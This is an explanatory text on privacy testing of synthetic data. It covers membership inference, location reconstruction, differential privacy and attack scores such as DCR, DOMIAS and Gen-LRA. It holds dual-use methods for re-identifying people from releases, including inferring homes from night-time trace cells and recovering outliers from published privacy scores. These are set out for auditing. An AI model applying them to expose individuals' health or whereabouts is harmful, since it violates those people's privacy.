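# Membership inference and location reconstruction as privacy tests for synthetic data

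## Synthetic data, and what an attack on it can reveal

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. An analyst fits a model to a sensitive dataset, such as a hospital's patient table or a phone company's location logs, and uses it to produce new rows with similar statistics. The organisation then shares the new rows instead of the originals. Since no new row describes a real person, many providers have treated synthetic data as inherently private. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) tested that belief on five kinds of model in *Synthetic Data* and found that it fails, most severely for people with unusual records.

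Boudewijn, Panfilo and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data*, use *generator* to mean the model or procedure that produces the synthetic records. The *release* is the dataset that the organisation hands over, and an outsider normally gets it without the generator. Real records used to fit the generator are *members*, and other real records are *non-members*. Organisations increasingly check a release by attacking it themselves. The two most relevant attacks here are *membership inference*, in which the attacker tries to work out whether a given person's record was a member, and *reconstruction*, in which the attacker uses a few known facts about a person to try to recover the rest.

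Governments already publish synthetic data. In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health released a synthetic table of the country's 2014 births, which Hod and Canetti (2024) describe in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*. According to *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), the table has about 166,000 records with six attributes each: birth month, mother's age, her number of live births including this one, week of gestation, sex and birth weight.

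### Fitting a generator and sampling from it

Suppose a clinic for a rare blood disorder keeps this table (the patients are invented, and a real table would be much longer):

| Age | Sex | District | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 34 | F | North | mild |
| 36 | F | North | mild |
| 35 | M | North | mild |
| 71 | M | Harbour | severe |

Stadler and colleagues describe generating synthetic data in two steps. A fitting procedure takes the real table, which they treat as a sample from a wider population, and approximates how often each combination of values occurs in that population (its joint distribution). The analyst then draws as many new rows from that approximation as the release needs. The approximation is always simpler than the population, so the release keeps some patterns and loses others. *Fidelity* means how closely the release follows the real population. For example, a release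 has low fidelity on age and illness if it gives 70-year-olds and 30-year-olds the same illness rates when their real rates differ.

Generators differ mainly in how they build the approximation. Marginal-based methods count. The simplest one that Stadler and colleagues tested, IndHist, records how often each value occurs in each column and then draws every column independently. On the clinic's table it would get the share of severe cases about right, but it would also produce severe cases in North, because it holds no link between district and stage. A Bayesian network adds such links by splitting the joint distribution into a chain of conditional ones, for instance

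p(age, district, stage) ≈ p(age) · p(district | age) · p(stage | age).

PrivBayes, the method behind the Israeli release, is a Bayesian network with random noise in the fitting.

Neural networks can generate synthetic rows without explicit counts. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks together. One turns random noise into rows, the other is trained to distinguish those rows from real ones, and the first improves as its rows become harder to distinguish. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each row into a few numbers and learns to expand them again, so that new numbers can be expanded into new rows. A diffusion model adds noise to real rows step by step and trains a network to reverse the process; to generate new rows, the analyst starts from pure noise and runs the reversal. A language model treats each row as text, such as "age 34, sex F, district North", and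 writes new rows one piece at a time. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (2025) tests a standard example of each: CTGAN, TVAE, TabDDPM and GReaT.

A location trace is a time-ordered list of places. For example, an invented person's Tuesday might be 06:50 flat, 08:30 office, 12:40 mosque, 17:15 clinic, 18:30 flat. GANs, VAEs and diffusion models can all produce traces, though this is harder than producing tables because stops must follow one another in a possible order along real streets. Some models instead take real traces as input and return altered versions. Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026) call these *blurring models* in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*. Each output corresponds to one real person, so the model can expose the people whose traces it alters as well as the people in its training data.

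### How artificial records leak

The crudest way for synthetic data to leak is by copying its training data. Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Tables Leak*, found that language-model generators often reproduce strings of digits from their training rows. In one run they gave TabPFN-v2, a transformer trained on tables, 128 real rows as examples and asked for new ones. An attacker with only the released synthetic data could then distinguish the rows in the prompt from unused rows without error. Attacks that measured ordinary numerical distance missed the leak, because two rows can be far apart numerically and still share long runs of digits. The amount of leakage varies a lot between models, and GPT-4o-mini leaked relatively little.

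A generator can also produce many rows close to a real record without copying it. GANs are prone to this. If a few plausible rows are enough to fool the opposing network, a GAN may keep producing variations on them, a failure called mode collapse. Boudewijn and colleagues point out that the release then closely resembles a small selection of real people but represents the population poorly. A dozen synthetic men between 69 and 73, all in Harbour and all severely ill, would let neighbours recognise the clinic's fourth patient.

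A synthetic release can also reveal information about a person by preserving a pattern in the real data. If every synthetic Harbour resident over 65 has the severe form of the disease, anyone who knows that a 71-year-old from Harbour attends the clinic can infer that he has the severe form, even though no row copies his record.

Unusual people run the greatest risk, because the generator has few similar records to average theirs with. Stadler and colleagues found that generators without explicit privacy protection left outliers vulnerable to an attacker trying to establish that they were in the original data. Careful training does not remove the problem. Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation*, stress that memorisation is distinct from overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on new data.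 Memorisation begins early in training and peaks when error on unseen data is lowest, which is when an engineer would sensibly stop training.

### Memorising a person and learning the population

The Harbour pattern could have two origins. The disorder may worsen with age, in which case a thousand other patients' records would have shown the same pattern, or the generator may have learned it from one man's record.

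Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, separates the harm a study's findings do to a person from the harm of taking part. In the example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. The finding would have harmed her just as much if she had stayed out of the study. A data holder can control only the harm that comes from her participation. To check for this kind of harm in a generator, one can fit it again without the person's record and repeat the attack. If the attack succeeds only when the record is included, *SoK* (2023) counts that as evidence of memorisation. If it succeeds both times, the attacker has learned something about the population.

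*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compared published attacks, which infer a person's hidden attribute from a trained model, with imputation, which fills in the missing value from population statistics. On two benchmark datasets, the attacks that could only query the model added little or nothing to what imputation achieved.

It is also impossible to tell from the output alone whether it leaks private information. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a school employee who publishes a "representative" grade average of 3.5. It looks harmless, but she took it from the alphabetically first pupil. She then combines the most common first name, the most common surname and the average grade into "John Smith, 3.1". A real John Smith joins the class a week later, but the statement reveals nothing about his record, which she did not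 use. Similarly, a synthetic row that happens to match a real patient is not a leak if the generator would have produced it without that patient's data.

One can object that this requires too little of data holders. If insurers learn from a release to avoid elderly people from Harbour, it hurts those people whether or not they were in the table. Nissim and colleagues accept this because nobody can stop others from taking part in a study, so a person can reasonably ask only for the protection they would have had by staying out. That is a judgement about what privacy is for, and the rest of the testing method adopts it, but the harm to the group is still real.

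### What each attack stands for

The harm from membership inference depends on what the people in a dataset have in common. If they are all patients with the same disease, learning that someone is in the dataset reveals their diagnosis. Boudewijn and colleagues give the example of a release meant for evaluating a treatment for a rare disease. An attacker who establishes that Giovanna was in the training set learns that she has the disease, without knowing any other column. For the Israeli birth table, membership would reveal that a woman had a baby in 2014, which most people who know her already know.

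Stadler and colleagues frame membership inference as a game. A coin flip determines whether the real table includes the target's record or a random other one. The data holder then fits a generator to the table and samples a synthetic release. The attacker sees the release and has to guess which record was included.

Reconstruction represents the risk that a record's contents will be exposed. In the clinic's table, the hidden value might be the stage. In a location trace, it is the places a person visited, which can reveal a lot about them. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) infer that a person's home is in the map cell where they appear most often between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and that their workplace is in the cell where they appear most often between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Public maps then label the remaining stops. An attacker who recovers the invented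 Tuesday trace above knows where the person lives, and can guess that he is a Muslim and that he is seeing a doctor.

### Why location traces are hard to hide

Removing the name from a location trace does very little to hide whose it is. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone records for one and a half million people, with times recorded by the hour and positions no finer than the nearest antenna. Four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of them. To name someone, an attacker still has to learn the four points from another source, but tagged photos or an afternoon of ordinary observation can supply them.

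Critics replied that such figures come from small datasets and that uniqueness would be much lower in a national one. One estimate put it at about 1% among some 20 million people. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) measured how uniqueness falls as a dataset grows to a million people, then extrapolated. Their model estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. The extrapolation depends on the model, so they also derived a lower bound that needs fewer assumptions. This bound is only 22% with four points but 87% with five, and both are well above the critics' 1%.

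YJMob100K, a modern release, contains the movements of 100,000 people in Japan, with coordinates and dates replaced by positions on an unlabelled grid and day numbers. Mishra and colleagues placed the grid over Nagoya by comparing the density of the traces with public population maps. They used public holidays to identify the first day as 15 September 2019, and a sudden drop in activity on day 27 fell on the day Typhoon Hagibis made landfall. In this dataset, one point singled out about 13% of people and two points about 97%. The pair of home and work locations alone was unique for roughly 68%.

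These are real traces with the labels removed. A synthetic release is harder to attack because the attacker cannot tell which parts of a synthetic trace come from a real one. But going by the numbers, if a synthetic trace copies even two or three stops at distinctive times unchanged, those stops may match only one person in the city.

### AUC, TPR and FPR

A tester grades a membership attack by running it on records whose status is known. Some are members, and the rest, called the *holdout*, are real records from the same population that were not used in the fitting. The attacker gives each record a score, higher for more likely members, and flags those above a threshold as members.

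The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker flags. If the attacker flags 30 of 100 members, the TPR is 30%. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker flags. If the attacker flags 1 of 100 holdout records, the FPR is 1%. The *area under the curve* (AUC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. If the member scores higher in 70 of every 100 such pairs, the AUC is 0.70, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

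AUC averages over everyone, so it can hide a severe privacy loss for a few people. If an attack recognises five members out of 100 with certainty and guesses blindly on the rest, its AUC is 0.525, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But at an FPR of 1%, its TPR is about 6%, six times what guessing would give. This is why testers such as Ward and colleagues report TPR at a low FPR alongside the AUC.

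### Differential privacy

An attack tests one way of getting at the data. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit that covers all of them, including those nobody has thought of yet. Dwork's definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains one extra record. A randomised procedure K satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

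Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, so a result that had a 10% chance without Mary's record can have at most a 27% chance with it. A smaller ε sets a stricter limit. Many neural-network methods satisfy a looser version that adds a small constant, δ, to the right-hand side.

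The inequality limits how well any membership inference attack can do. Let S be the set of releases that lead the attacker to answer "member". The probability of S is the attack's TPR when the target's record is in the data and its FPR when it is not, so TPR can never exceed e^ε times FPR. At ε = 1 and an FPR of 1%, no attack can identify more than about 2.7% of members.

The Israeli birth table has ε = 9.98, so the factor is about 21,600, and the definition would permit an attack with a TPR above 99.99% at the same 1% FPR. This is a worst-case limit, and real attacks may fall far short of it, but a reader told only that the table is "differentially private" would probably imagine a stronger guarantee.

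Differential privacy is a guarantee about the procedure that fits the generator, so nobody can find it by inspecting a finished release. The procedure provides the guarantee by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy, most of all for small groups. "Small groups in the data of any sort tend to stand out more," says Gary Howarth of the US standards agency NIST, which published guidelines on evaluating such guarantees in 2025.

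For traces, the protection also depends on what counts as one record, and Bouras and colleagues distinguish several choices. If a record is a single stop, the guarantee may hide whether the man in the example was at the clinic on one particular Tuesday, but not his weekly visits. If a record is everything a person ever contributed, the guarantee gives the protection most people would expect, but it requires far more noise. Two releases with the same ε can therefore give very different protection.

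An implementation can also violate a privacy guarantee that holds in theory. Stadler and colleagues examined existing implementations of two popular differentially private generators and found that some programming decisions broke the formal guarantee and left certain records open to attack. They had to write corrected versions before they could test the methods fairly.

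## Choosing the attacker and splitting the data

Before running an attack, a tester has to decide which records to test, what the attacker knows, what counts as one person's data, and which real records to keep away from the generator. Each decision can change the score a lot, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing them, yet researchers often don't report them. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, reviewed recent papers at major machine-learning venues and found that researchers often use synthetic data in privacy-sensitive settings without describing the attacker they have in mind.

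### The membership game

Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, describe a membership test as a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the data holder:

1. The challenger draws a table of real records from the population.
2. The challenger fits a generator to the table and samples a release.
3. The challenger flips a coin. On heads they pick a random member, and on tails they draw a new record from the population.
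4. The attacker receives that record, plus whatever else the rules allow.
5. The attacker guesses whether the record was a member.

One round gives only a right or wrong guess, so the tester plays many and computes the AUC or TPR. Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* that what the result measures depends on which steps the tester repeats. Running steps 1 and 2 once and repeating the rest with different records takes the least computation. This tests one actual release and needs only a single fit for thousands of records, but the result describes the members as a group. If the attack flags 6% of them at an FPR of 1%, some members are probably exposed, but the attacker has had only one try at each, so the tester cannot say how exposed any particular person is.

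To measure one person's risk, the tester plays the version of the game that Stadler and colleagues used, in which a coin flip decides whether the target is in the table, and refits the generator for every round. Testers have usually redrawn the other rows for each fit, but *Lost in the Averages* (Krčo, Guépin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this averages the person's risk over all the tables they might have been in. The 71-year-old from Harbour is the only patient of his kind in the table the clinic is releasing. If the tester redraws the other rows from a larger pool, the new rows will often include other elderly men from Harbour, who make him harder to spot, so the average can understate his risk in the released table.

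Krčo and colleagues propose keeping the table fixed and changing only the random seed of the fitting procedure. For each record, they fitted 500 generators to the full table and 500 to a copy in which a random record replaced the target, then ran the same attack on all of them. They used tables of 1,000 rows from two census datasets and two generators, Synthpop (based on decision trees) and a Bayesian network. They called a record high-risk if the attack's AUC on it was above 0.8. In the usual game, between 73% and 94% of these high-risk records had an AUC of 0.8 or below, depending on the dataset and generator. The 94% was for Synthpop on the Adult dataset (US census records). One record had an AUC of 0.62 in the usual game, but when the table was fixed, its AUC ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 across 15 tables.

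The 94% is a share of only the high-risk records. In the same experiment, the two estimates differed by more than 0.1 for only 15% of all records. The 94% also counts errors in only one direction, and records picked because they score high in one table tend to score lower on average across tables. The gap between the two estimates shrinks as tables grow, but it had not closed at 10,000 rows. Even so, the records the usual game misses are the ones a publisher most needs to find.

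Fixing the table takes a lot of computation. In a 2024 draft of the same paper, Guépin, Krčo and colleagues report between 1.2 and 4.2 hours of processor time per record, so testing all 1,000 rows would take at least 50 days of processor time. With a neural generator that takes hours to fit, testing even one record would be a large job. A sensible compromise is to play the game that needs less computation on the actual release with every available record, and the fixed-table game on a handful of the most unusual people.

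### What the attacker holds

The standard names for levels of access are confusing. Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *TAPAS*, a toolbox of attacks, use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the algorithm and can run it on any data. In the survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a black-box attacker can draw samples from the fitted generator itself. The first attacker may have nothing but public code, while the second can ask the publisher's own model for a million more rows. It is safer to list what the attacker holds:

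| The attacker holds | They can | Assume this when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The release | Look for synthetic rows close to the target | Always |
| Auxiliary data | Separate what is common in the population from what is common only in the release | Similar records exist elsewhere |
| The algorithm | Fit their own copies with and without the target (shadow models) | The publisher documents its method, or uses a standard tool |
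| Queries to the generator | Draw unlimited rows, or rows of a chosen kind | Customers can use the generator |
| The generator's weights | Measure how the fitted model responds to the target | The publisher hands over the model |

*Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) found that auxiliary data helped an attacker far more than querying the generator did. The experiments attacked ten especially vulnerable records in two census datasets, with two generators, and the attacker always knew the algorithm. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. An attacker with only the released synthetic data was right 62.8% of the time, one who could also query the generator 65.5%, and one with auxiliary data about 77%.

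The release-only attacker in that experiment fits a second generator to the release and uses its output in place of auxiliary data. This works poorly when the target was a member, because the substitute data already contain traces of the target, which makes it harder to distinguish data generated with the target from data generated without it. When the experimenters removed this problem artificially, accuracy rose to 85.8%, higher than with real auxiliary data. No attacker can do that today, but a publisher should not rely on attackers lacking auxiliary data to protect people.

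Knowing the algorithm can also help the attacker a lot. Marginal-based generators measure only some combinations of columns. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (2024) describes an attacker who runs the algorithm several times on auxiliary data, notes which combinations it tends to choose, and then looks for the target's values in those combinations.

*MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of attacks with and without the model's weights. It describes a competition to attack diffusion models fitted to bank records. All teams had the synthetic data and 30 practice models with known members, but only one group had the weights of the models under attack. On single tables, the winner identified 46% of members at an FPR of 10% with the weights and 25% without them. On linked tables, the figures were 35% and 23%.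 Having the weights should never hurt attackers, since they can ignore them. But among the linked-table teams with the weights, only the winner did significantly better than guessing, while the runner-up without them reached 20%. A low score for an attacker with more access may therefore mean only that the attack was badly designed.

The strongest attacker in common use, and the one differential privacy guards against, knows every other record in the table but not whether the target is there. In the 2024 draft, this knowledge raised the mean AUC on 500 records from 0.601 to 0.792 when the table stayed fixed, but only from 0.600 to 0.636 when the tester redrew it. Averaging over tables can therefore remove most of the advantage of using a stronger attacker.

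Ward, Wang and Cheng think a publisher should test against an attacker who has the release and auxiliary data but no knowledge of the generator, because the publisher can keep the algorithm secret. *Synth-MIA* (2025) takes the same position. This assumption suits a hospital that releases one table with no other information. It suits public agencies less well because they usually explain their methods; the method behind the Israeli birth table is public, for example. Houssiau and colleagues treat knowledge of the algorithm as the normal assumption, in line with good security practice, and that seems the better default. Secrecy is an easy extra precaution, but a test that relies on it becomes worthless if an employee names the software in a talk.

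Privacy tests need to assume a stronger attacker when a product keeps its generator running. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) reports that vendors between 2018 and 2022 mostly produced one synthetic dataset and discarded the generator. Many now keep the generator and let customers query it, retrain it and request particular kinds of rows. A test of one sample table does not cover what an attacker could do with that access.

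### One row is not always one person

The game as described treats each row as a separate person, which is often false. *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables* (Tapre, 2026) uses a public table of US diabetes patients with 101,766 hospital stays from 71,518 patients. The 16,773 patients who appear more than once account for about 46% of the rows.

Suppose the man from Harbour visited the clinic at 71 and again at 72, with severe disease both times. If the tester splits the table by row, the first visit may go to the generator and the second to the holdout. The generator then produces several severely ill Harbour men in their early seventies, and the attack flags both visits. The attacker is right both times, because the man was in the training data. But the tester counts the second visit as a false positive and has to raise the threshold to get the FPR back to 1%. Some real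 members then fall below the threshold, and the release looks safer than it is.

Location data make this worse. A commuter leaves the same flat for the same office on Monday and Tuesday. If Monday's trace goes to the generator and Tuesday's to the holdout, the attack's AUC could be near 0.5 even if the generator copied everybody's home and workplace, because the holdout traces would match the release about as well as the members' traces do. In both cases, the remedy is to split by person, keeping all of a person's rows on the same side, as Tapre did.

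Splitting by person prevents this error, but the tester still has to decide how much data the coin flip in the game adds or removes. *SoK* places two units between a single stop and everything a person contributed: a window of consecutive events and a whole trace. The window is useful when something sensitive, such as a hospital visit, covers several points. Protecting single stops works badly because each point reveals information about its neighbours, which attackers have used to undo the noise. *SoK* recommends the whole trace as a compromise between privacy and usefulness, with special care for places that recur across traces, such as home and work.

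If a generator gives each trace differential privacy with ε = 0.1, a person with m traces is only guaranteed ε = 0.1 × m. For a regular traveller who contributes 250 daily traces, ε is 25, which is too loose to give meaningful protection. When a dataset follows people over months, the membership inference game should therefore add or remove all of a person's traces at once.

In the competition on bank records, each record was a single transaction. The database held about a million transactions by some 5,300 clients, and each generator learned from a sample of 20,000. If the organisers sampled row by row, an average client would have about four transactions in each sample, and most holdout transactions would belong to clients who were also in the training data. In that case, the 46% is the share of transactions an attacker can recognise, and the share of clients could be quite different.

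### Members and holdout must come from the same place

Members and holdout records should differ only in whether the generator was trained on them. If they differ in some other way, an attacker can tell them apart without learning anything from the release.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how misleading a membership test can be when members and non-members can be told apart without the model. They examined eight datasets built to test membership attacks on large models trained on web data. In one, the members were Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members were pages about events after the start of 2023. The best published attack on it had a TPR of 43.2% at an FPR of 5%. A simple classifier that used only the words on each page, and not the model, reached 94.7% at the same FPR. Such "blind"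 classifiers beat the best published attack on all eight datasets. Even a gap of one month was enough, because articles from March 2023 were about 25 times more likely than February's to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a conference whose deadline fell that month.

Synthetic data testers can make the same mistake. An organisation might fit its generator to all of its 2024 records, leaving no holdout, and use 2025 records instead. By then a hospital may have changed its diagnosis codes, or a city may have opened a metro line. Holdout traces from a different city would be worse, since the coordinates alone would show which traces were in the training data. These differences usually make a release look leakier than it is, but they can also hide a leak if the holdout happens to contain more ordinary people, whose records resemble the synthetic ones.

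The best protection is to split people at random before fitting anything. Tapre used 60% of each table to train the generator and 20% as the holdout. It used another 10% to set the attack's threshold and the last 10% as a control release with no link to the training data. The threshold needs separate records because one tuned on the holdout would automatically give the desired FPR there. Blurring models need a holdout for both the traces they learn from and the traces they alter.

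If the organisation has already fitted the generator on every record, it can refit it on a random subset and attack that version. This tests a slightly different release, but probably overstates the risk of the real one, since Krčo and colleagues found that attacks got weaker as tables grew.

A tester can check any split by training a classifier to tell members from holdout records without the release, then testing it on unseen records. *FiMMIA* (2025) uses this check and expects an AUC of about 0.5 from a fair split. However, the AUC can miss differences between members and holdout records that appear only among unusual records. *FiMMIA* found the image dataset LAION-MI mostly free of differences between the two groups, but Das and colleagues, using only its captions, identified 8.9% of members at an FPR of 1%, against 2.5% for the best published attack. The tester should therefore also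 report this check's TPR at a low FPR.

If a generator is built on a pretrained model, that model may already have been trained on the holdout, for example when the data come from a public table such as Adult. A random split cannot prevent this. A model that learned the whole table in pretraining may reproduce holdout rows as readily as members, so the memorisation gap disappears even though the model has memorised both. Developers often do not disclose their training data, so the tester may be unable to check. Records collected after the model's training ended would avoid this problem, but the members and holdout would again come from different periods. Private, unpublished records are a better choice.

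A second model can help separate the two effects. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats its test with the same records and labels on a "blind" model that has entirely different pretraining data. Any success on the blind model must come from differences between the groups of records, so only the additional success on the original model counts as evidence that it saw the data.

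## Testing membership in a synthetic table

After splitting the data and deciding what the attacker knows, the tester scores records. Scoring can take less than a second for a whole table or several hours for a single person.

### Distance to the closest record

The cheapest attack uses only the release. The attacker scales the columns so that they are comparable, measures the distance d from the target's record x to every synthetic row s, and keeps the smallest. This is the *distance to closest record* (DCR). Members should have closer synthetic neighbours than non-members, so the score is the distance with its sign reversed:

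score(x) = −min d(x, s).

The distance d can be measured in several ways. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (Pathak, Basak and Jana, 2026) uses Gower's distance, which averages the differences across columns. A category counts as 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't, and a number counts as its absolute difference divided by the column's range. Suppose ages at the clinic span 50 years and the release contains a 70-year-old man from Harbour with severe disease. The real 71-year-old differs from that row by 1/50 on age and matches it on the other three columns, so his DCR is (1/50)/4 = 0.005.

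A 35-year-old woman from North with mild disease would have an equally close neighbour even if she had never visited the clinic, because the release is full of women like her. An attacker with auxiliary data can correct for this by also measuring the distance to the closest auxiliary record r:

score(x) = min d(x, r) − min d(x, s).

The woman's two distances are about equal, so her score is close to zero. The man's nearest auxiliary record is probably far away, so his score is high. *Synth-MIA* offers a software library of 13 attacks, including this one under the name DCR-Diff. Its printed formula has a minus sign before both distances, which looks like a mistake because it would lower the scores of isolated people instead of raising them.

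Another variant is the *nearest-neighbour distance ratio*. For each synthetic row, the tester divides the distance to the closest real record by the distance to the second closest. A ratio near 0 means the row closely resembles one real person, and a ratio near 1 means it lies among several. The ratio is misleading when one person has several rows. If the Harbour man visited the clinic at 71 and again at 72, a synthetic man halfway between the two records is equally far from both, so the ratio is 1. That looks safe, although both records belong to the same person.

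Another method, from Pathak and colleagues, converts distances into probabilities. It fits one smooth curve to the distances of known members and another to those of known non-members. A record's membership probability is the height of the first curve at its distance, divided by the sum of both heights. This version is a tool for testers, since only the data holder knows who the members are. Across four datasets and six generators, its accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 97.5% for a Bayesian network fitted to Texas hospital records. The curves reflect any difference in distance between the two groups, whatever its cause, so a result as high as 97.5% is a good reason to check that records were split fairly between members and non-members.

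### Distance as a pass mark

Researchers often use DCR as a pass/fail test for a release. In one common version, the tester measures the distance from each training record to the closest synthetic row and to the closest holdout record. The release fails if the synthetic row is closer for significantly more than half of the training records. The idea is that synthetic rows should be no closer to the members than other real people are.

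This test can miss a serious leak. Suppose a generator fitted to 1,000 patients copies 100 of them exactly and fills the rest of the release with unrealistic rows that resemble nobody. The nearest synthetic row is closer than the nearest holdout record for only the 100 copied patients. That share is 10%, far below the 50% limit, so the release passes even though it contains 100 real patients' records.

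*The DCR Delusion* (Yao and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of failure in releases that had passed distance tests for privacy but were highly vulnerable to membership inference. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) compared DCR with stronger attacks on 11 generators and three datasets. DCR consistently indicated a risk in only 3 of the 33 combinations. A much more computationally intensive attack, aimed at the most isolated record in each dataset, did so in 19 of the 21 combinations tested. One generator was PrivBayes with ε = 1,000, which gives almost no protection. On the Adult census data, its DCR share was 34%, which easily passes the test, but the more computationally intensive attack had an AUC of 0.80.

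*Synth-MIA* also found that DCR shares were only weakly correlated with the success of the best attack (r = 0.225), but its evidence is less clear. The share averaged between 0.74 and 0.77 for each of nine generators, including a differentially private one. In that experiment the release had at least eight times as many rows as the real table used for comparison. A larger table usually contains a closer neighbour, so the share would have been well above 0.5 even without a leak. Scassola and colleagues avoided this problem by using tables of equal size.

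Publishing the scores can leak data, because the tester computes them from the real records. In an earlier paper, Ganev and De Cristofaro attacked generators that came with similarity-based privacy scores. By generating data and watching the scores, they recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data. A company that lets customers request new rows and shows them a privacy score each time gives an attacker the same opportunity.

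### Density ratios

An attacker can also count the synthetic rows near the target, instead of measuring only the distance to the closest one. Several early attacks did this and performed badly. In a competition at NeurIPS 2020, none of the attackers beat random guessing on half or more of the datasets. Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (2023) that such results gave a false impression of privacy. A cluster of synthetic rows may form because the generator memorised someone or because many real people are alike, and an attacker cannot tell which from the released table alone.

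Their attack, DOMIAS, divides the density of the release at the target by the density of the population at the same point, which the attacker estimates from auxiliary data:

score(x) = p_S(x) / p_R(x).

Here are two invented records from the clinic, with densities expressed as the number of similar people per 1,000:

| Record | Release | Population | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman, 35, North, mild | 88 | 80 | 1.1 |
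| Man, 71, Harbour, severe | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |

An attacker who uses only the release would rank the woman above the man, 88 to 4. The ratio reverses the order because the release contains about the expected number of women like her but eight times the expected number of men like him.

Dividing the densities also removes the effect of an arbitrary choice, the scale used for each column. If the attacker replaces income with its logarithm, the same people spread over a different scale, so both densities change by the same factor at any given point and their ratio stays the same. This holds for the true densities, but an attacker has to estimate them, and the estimates do depend on how the columns are encoded.

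Estimating the ratio is the main difficulty. A sample of 1,000 auxiliary records would contain, on average, half a person like the Harbour man. His ratio is 4 if the sample contains one such person and 2 if it contains two. If it contains none, the attacker has to divide by zero. Attackers therefore use a *kernel density estimator*, which places a small bump on each record and adds up the bumps, so that nearby records count too. van Breugel and colleagues found that this estimator suited small samples, while a neural network did better with more data. They also found that a rough guess at the population, based on published summary statistics, worked better than no population estimate.

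The improvement matters most for small groups. In private data on about 40,000 heart-failure patients, one small cluster consisted of people taking a particular kind of blood-pressure drug. DOMIAS identified members significantly better in this cluster than in the rest of the data. Most earlier attacks did worse there than elsewhere, so a tester relying on them would have concluded that these patients were safer than average.

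A high ratio shows that the generator produces too many people of a certain kind, but not whose record caused this. If the generator copied a 69-year-old man from Harbour, a similar 71-year-old man also gets a high ratio, even if he was never in the training data. A generator that fits the data badly distorts the ratio too.

### Local likelihood

Ward and colleagues designed Gen-LRA (generative likelihood ratio attack) to measure the target's own influence. The attacker has the release and auxiliary data and proceeds as follows:

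1. Fit a kernel density estimator to the auxiliary data.
2. Add the target's record to the auxiliary data and fit a second one.
3. Find the k synthetic rows closest to the target, usually ten.
4. Calculate how much more likely those rows are under the second estimator than under the first.

With R for the auxiliary data, the score is

score(x) = Σ [log p_{R+x}(s) − log p_R(s)],

summed over the k rows. If there are m auxiliary records and K(s − x) is the height at s of the bump on the target, each term is approximately

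(1 / (m + 1)) · (K(s − x) / p_R(s) − 1).

A term is large when the synthetic row is close to the target (high K) and few people in the population are like it (low p_R). With 999 auxiliary records and a bump height of 2, a synthetic row close to the Harbour man, where the population density is 0.01, contributes (200 − 1)/1,000, or about 0.2. A row close to the woman from North, where the density is 1, contributes (2 − 1)/1,000, or 0.001. Rows too far away to be affected by the bump contribute −0.001 each. Three rows close to the man add about 0.6 to his score, while ten rows close to the woman add 0.01 to hers.

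Ward and colleagues criticise DOMIAS for not testing whether the target influenced the release. But their formula for Gen-LRA also uses density ratios, summing them over synthetic rows near the target instead of taking one at the target. If the generator copied the 69-year-old, the copies are also close to the 71-year-old, so he still gets a high score. Gen-LRA's advantage is instead that it combines evidence from several rows.

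This advantage was tested in a simulation that controlled how the generator memorised people. The real records had 40 columns and were drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. On average, half of the synthetic rows were fresh draws from the same distribution, and the rest were training records with random noise added. When the noise was small, DCR, DOMIAS and Gen-LRA with k = 1 each had an AUC of about 0.69. With moderate noise, DCR and DOMIAS did much worse, because no single synthetic row was reliably closest to the person it came from, while Gen-LRA with k = 10 still worked. With heavy noise, every attack failed.

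The best k depends on how the generator memorises, which an attacker cannot know in advance. When the generator produced near copies of training records, k = 10 identified fewer members without false positives than k = 1, because the nine extra rows only added noise. Ward and colleagues point out that testers know the true members, so they can try every k with almost no extra computation and report the strongest result. That is sensible for finding leaks, but a tester should choose k on one set of records and measure the AUC on another, or some of the reported leakage will be due to chance.

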